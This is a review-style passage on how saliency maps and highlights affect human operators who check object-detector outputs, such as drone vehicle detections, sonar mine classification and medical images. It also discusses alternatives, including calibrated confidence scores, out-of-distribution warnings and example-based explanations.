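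### Highlights that draw attention away from other targets

A highlight shows people where to look and, indirectly, where they need not look. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied this in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Participants judged whether images of chocolate moulds contained any faulty bars. A simulated AI system always showed whether it had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment it also drew a box around the supposed fault.

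The researchers controlled whether the system was right and where the box appeared:

| System's answer | Actual state of the mould | Highlight |
|---|---|---|
| faulty | faulty | on the fault |
| faulty | faulty | on an intact area |
| faulty | intact | on an intact area |
| intact | faulty | none |
| intact | intact | none |

The boxes made people faster and, when they marked the real fault, also reduced errors. When a box marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, people made more errors than with the system's answer alone. Eye tracking showed that this happened because participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the real fault less often. Individuals differed widely, so an average may describe few of them well.

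The experiment shows how a highlight can affect a search, but the researchers drew its highlights by hand, as boxes. RISE and Grad-CAM produce blurred patches of varying intensity, which might direct attention less strongly. The moulds were also far more orderly than a landscape, and none of the faults were camouflaged.

Earlier research on visual cues found the same effect in more difficult scenes. Müller and colleagues cite studies of mammography, luggage screening, endoscopic surgery and military terrain monitoring in which people found marked targets more accurately but missed more unmarked ones, an effect researchers call attentional tunnelling. In mammography, marks on healthy tissue led some readers to conclude that a patient with cancer was healthy.

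The cues that help most also carry the highest risk, because people search less on their own when a cue is reliable and so are more likely to make a mistake on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The shape of the cue also matters. In one study of radiological images, readers found more tumours inside a circle drawn around a suspected tumour when the circle was closed than when it was dashed, but they missed more tumours outside it.

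For a detector, the bounding box creates much of this risk even without a saliency map. Suppose a drone frame shows two tanks, one in a clearing and one under trees, and the detector finds only the one in the clearing. The box draws the operator's eye there. A map adds colours to interpret, which may hold the operator's attention there for longer. If the map lies over the image, it also covers details of the tank that the operator needs to check. An experiment on maps for detectors should therefore compare a box alone with a box and a map, and count how many unmarked objects people find with each. Comparing a box and a map with an unmarked image would mix the effect of the map with the effect of the box.

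### A hot spot that makes the wrong class look right

People tend to assume a model is right when its map highlights a sensible part of the image. Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made participants agree more often with wrong predictions, and in some experiments clear, well-placed maps raised agreement with both right and wrong predictions.

Suppose a detector labels a civilian lorry with a long tubular load as "rocket launcher", and the map highlights the load. This looks like confirmation to the operator, because the load is what a person would check. But the map only shows that the load raised the "rocket launcher" score, not that the load is a launcher. If the detector had correctly answered "lorry", the map might have highlighted much the same area, since the load and the cab are the most distinctive parts of the vehicle. In three of the studies that Müller reviews,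 maps for correct and incorrect predictions looked almost identical. She suggests that this is why the maps failed to help people spot the errors.

An operator who sees only the map and the label also can't tell how strong the evidence is, as the "boxer" map of Selvaraju and colleagues' altered photograph showed.

Subtracting the map for the second most likely class, as Petsiuk and colleagues did for the television and the microwave, would remove the heat that the two classes share. If the cab disappears and the load remains, the operator knows that the load distinguished the two classes. However, the operator must still identify the load, and a difference map takes longer to understand than an ordinary one.

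Saliency maps can mislead experts. Sayres and colleagues tested doctors who graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. With the maps, the doctors were more accurate on diseased eyes but less accurate on healthy ones, which they more often diagnosed as diseased. Overall accuracy did not improve. A similar effect on operators would produce more false targets and would be hard to see in an average score. The comparison is limited because the doctors had clear, close-up pictures, while an operator may have only 20 blurred pixels.

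### Sonar operators hunting for mines

The experiment closest to military use concerns underwater mines. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (Richard, Habonneau and colleagues, 2024) used images from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines sound echoes from a series of positions. Operators classified objects with different levels of help, ranging from none to a neural network's answer with a heatmap that explained it.

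The heatmaps did not improve the operators' classifications, and they increased response times. Half of the operators still saw some use in them, so a survey of opinions alone could have made the maps look moderately successful. A related paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, specifies that the tests measured the probability of correct classification, the probability of false alarms, and time. It reports the same findings, so it shouldn't count as an independent result.

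Slower responses matter in this work. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Mine-Hunter's Sonar Operators*, a talk listed by the Belgian Royal Military Academy, describes how operators must search large areas of seabed and tell mines from harmless debris, often at the limit of their attention. If a map added five seconds per object, checking 200 objects would take almost 17 minutes longer.

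The network in this experiment classified single objects but did not search for them, and sonar images differ from drone video. A heatmap over a detector's box in a colour image might be easier to read. Still, the result agrees with the medical studies, in which experts usually classified no better with maps than without them.

Experts may also use maps differently from the laypeople in most experiments. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues recorded eye movements during target detection in radar images and found that professional analysts and novices had strikingly different search patterns. In a study of bone fractures that Müller reviews, more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, while less experienced radiologists were affected more by the colours. Grad-CAM and D-RISE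 maps of small vehicles are coarse, so they would help experts less than finer maps if the same holds for military images.

### Maps on request

In a report on explanation methods for military deep learning, the Swedish Defence Research Agency wrote that explanations should help users understand how their systems behave, let specialists learn from tactics a system has discovered, help ensure that systems comply with the law, and help developers find faults before deployment. The agency judged the techniques useful mainly for finding faults and thought the other purposes needed more research. It considered the field to be in its infancy at the time, but the user studies that Müller later reviewed also support the view that the techniques help developers more than users.

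One response is to show operators fewer maps. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, designed a system called Digital Shield around this idea. A YOLOv8 detector runs continuously on aerial images, and the system computes an explanation only under one of three conditions:

1. The detection belongs to a high-priority class, such as a tank, artillery, an aircraft or a weapon.
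2. Its confidence lies in an uncertain range, for example between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The operator asks for an explanation.

Digital Shield uses SHAP, but the same conditions could trigger D-RISE or a gradient method. The design keeps the explanations from slowing down the detector, which processes 35 frames per second. It should also show operators fewer heatmaps, though in a column of tanks every detection would still trigger one. Al-Omari and colleagues don't report how long an explanation takes, so we can't tell whether it would arrive in time to affect a decision.

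No operators tested the system. Al-Omari and colleagues call its effect on trust "outside the scope" of their work and propose later studies of decision accuracy, decision time and confidence. The paper's title and its claims about supporting operators are therefore based only on the system's design.

The second condition, showing a map for detections with confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, could backfire. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues that Müller reviews, people classified images of digits with the help of an AI system. Maps made them agree more with its unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones. If operators reacted to vehicles in the same way, they would accept more of the detections they should be most careful about. The condition also shows no map when the detector labels a civilian lorry a "military truck" with 0.9 confidence, or when it overlooks a vehicle.

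Al-Omari and colleagues suggest that an operator could dismiss an alert if the map shows that the detection depends on a shadow instead of a vehicle. But in Ben Hassine's aerial photographs, shadows also seemed to contribute to correct detections, so an operator who followed this rule might reject real vehicles. Al-Omari and colleagues also expect maps to reveal details that separate enemy vehicles from friendly ones. The 12 classes in their dataset include tanks, trucks and civilian vehicles but do not distinguish friend from enemy, so the detector has not learned a difference that a map could show.

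*From transparency to trust* (July 2026) describes a doctoral project at Tilburg University that is meant to test operators' trust directly. The project has four parts: a review of explanations for object detection, a method for detectors that combine infrared and colour images, a design study with people from different parts of the defence sector, and an experiment. The experiment will examine whether explanations support "epistemic trust", roughly the well-founded acceptance of a system as a source of knowledge, or lead to overreliance when the system's reliability changes. It has no results yet.

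It makes sense to test the maps with a detector whose reliability changes. An operator who has worked with a good detector on clear days learns to accept its output. If fog then reduces its accuracy from 95% to 60%, the operator needs to become more sceptical quickly. A map that still shows a compact hot spot on each supposed vehicle could delay that adjustment, while one that spreads into the background might prompt it. The experiment would need to record how often operators accept false detections before and after the drop in accuracy, because a questionnaire about trust could miss the difference.

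### What an operator needs besides a map

A saliency map doesn't show how likely a detection is to be correct. The confidence score looks like this probability but often isn't. If only 70 of 100 detections with a confidence of about 0.9 are correct, the operator should read 0.9 as a 70% chance of being correct. Developers can measure this difference on labelled images not used in training and correct the displayed score.

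Even a corrected score depends on how common the objects are. Suppose a detector finds 90% of tanks and reports one false tank per 100 images. In 1,000 images that contain 200 tanks, it reports 180 real tanks and 10 false ones, so about 5% of its reports are wrong. In 1,000 images from an area with only two tanks, it reports about two real tanks and 10 false ones, so roughly 85% are wrong. The map of a false tank may look the same in both areas. An operator would learn more from each area's recent record of confirmed and rejected detections than from the map.

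In the experiments, confidence scores let participants adjust their agreement to the model's confidence, a benefit that people hope to get from maps but that the maps did not provide. Adding maps to a score improved performance in some studies, made no difference in others and harmed it in at least one. A display that shows only a map and a class name therefore leaves out the confidence score, which is simpler and probably more useful than the map.

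An ordinary map also leaves out the scores of the other classes, which can affect how the operator should respond. If "tank" scores 0.48 and "armoured carrier" scores 0.45, the operator can be fairly sure that an armoured vehicle is there and can look for the features that separate the two types. If "tank" scores 0.48 and nothing else scores above 0.05, there may be no vehicle at all. A system could show these scores in one line of text, provided the detector's software returns more than the most probable class, which the standard YOLOv8 software does not.

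A saliency map also does not show whether the image resembles the training data. A detector trained on summer photographs may report a tank in snow with high confidence, and a saliency method will produce a map for it as for any other detection. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps helped people evaluate models that relied on misleading cues, but not models given a kind of image absent from their training data. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and rely on the labels.

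A separate check can warn the operator when an image is unlike those the detector was trained on, which a heatmap doesn't show. The check compares the detector's internal features for the new image with those for its training images, and triggers a warning if the distance is greater than for, say, 99% of ordinary test images. This check can fail too, because an image may be unfamiliar in a way that these features don't capture.

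Showing similar training images next to a detection gives the operator some of the same information in a form that needs no statistics. If the nearest examples for a "rocket launcher" are all lorries with pipes, the operator has a concrete reason to doubt the label. Example-based explanations outperformed saliency maps in most of the comparisons Müller found, and maps usually worked better when combined with examples or named concepts. Many of these studies came from researchers promoting a new method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Military systems may also be unable to show training images because the images are secret or belong to the supplier.

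Fok and Weld, whom Müller cites, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. A saliency map does this when the detector relied on the wrong part of the image, for example when the map highlights an empty patch of road. To identify an object, an operator may gain more from an enlarged view of the original pixels, a second frame from another angle or the matching infrared image. Experiments could give one group the map and another group one of these alternatives for the same length of time, then compare how many false detections each group accepts.
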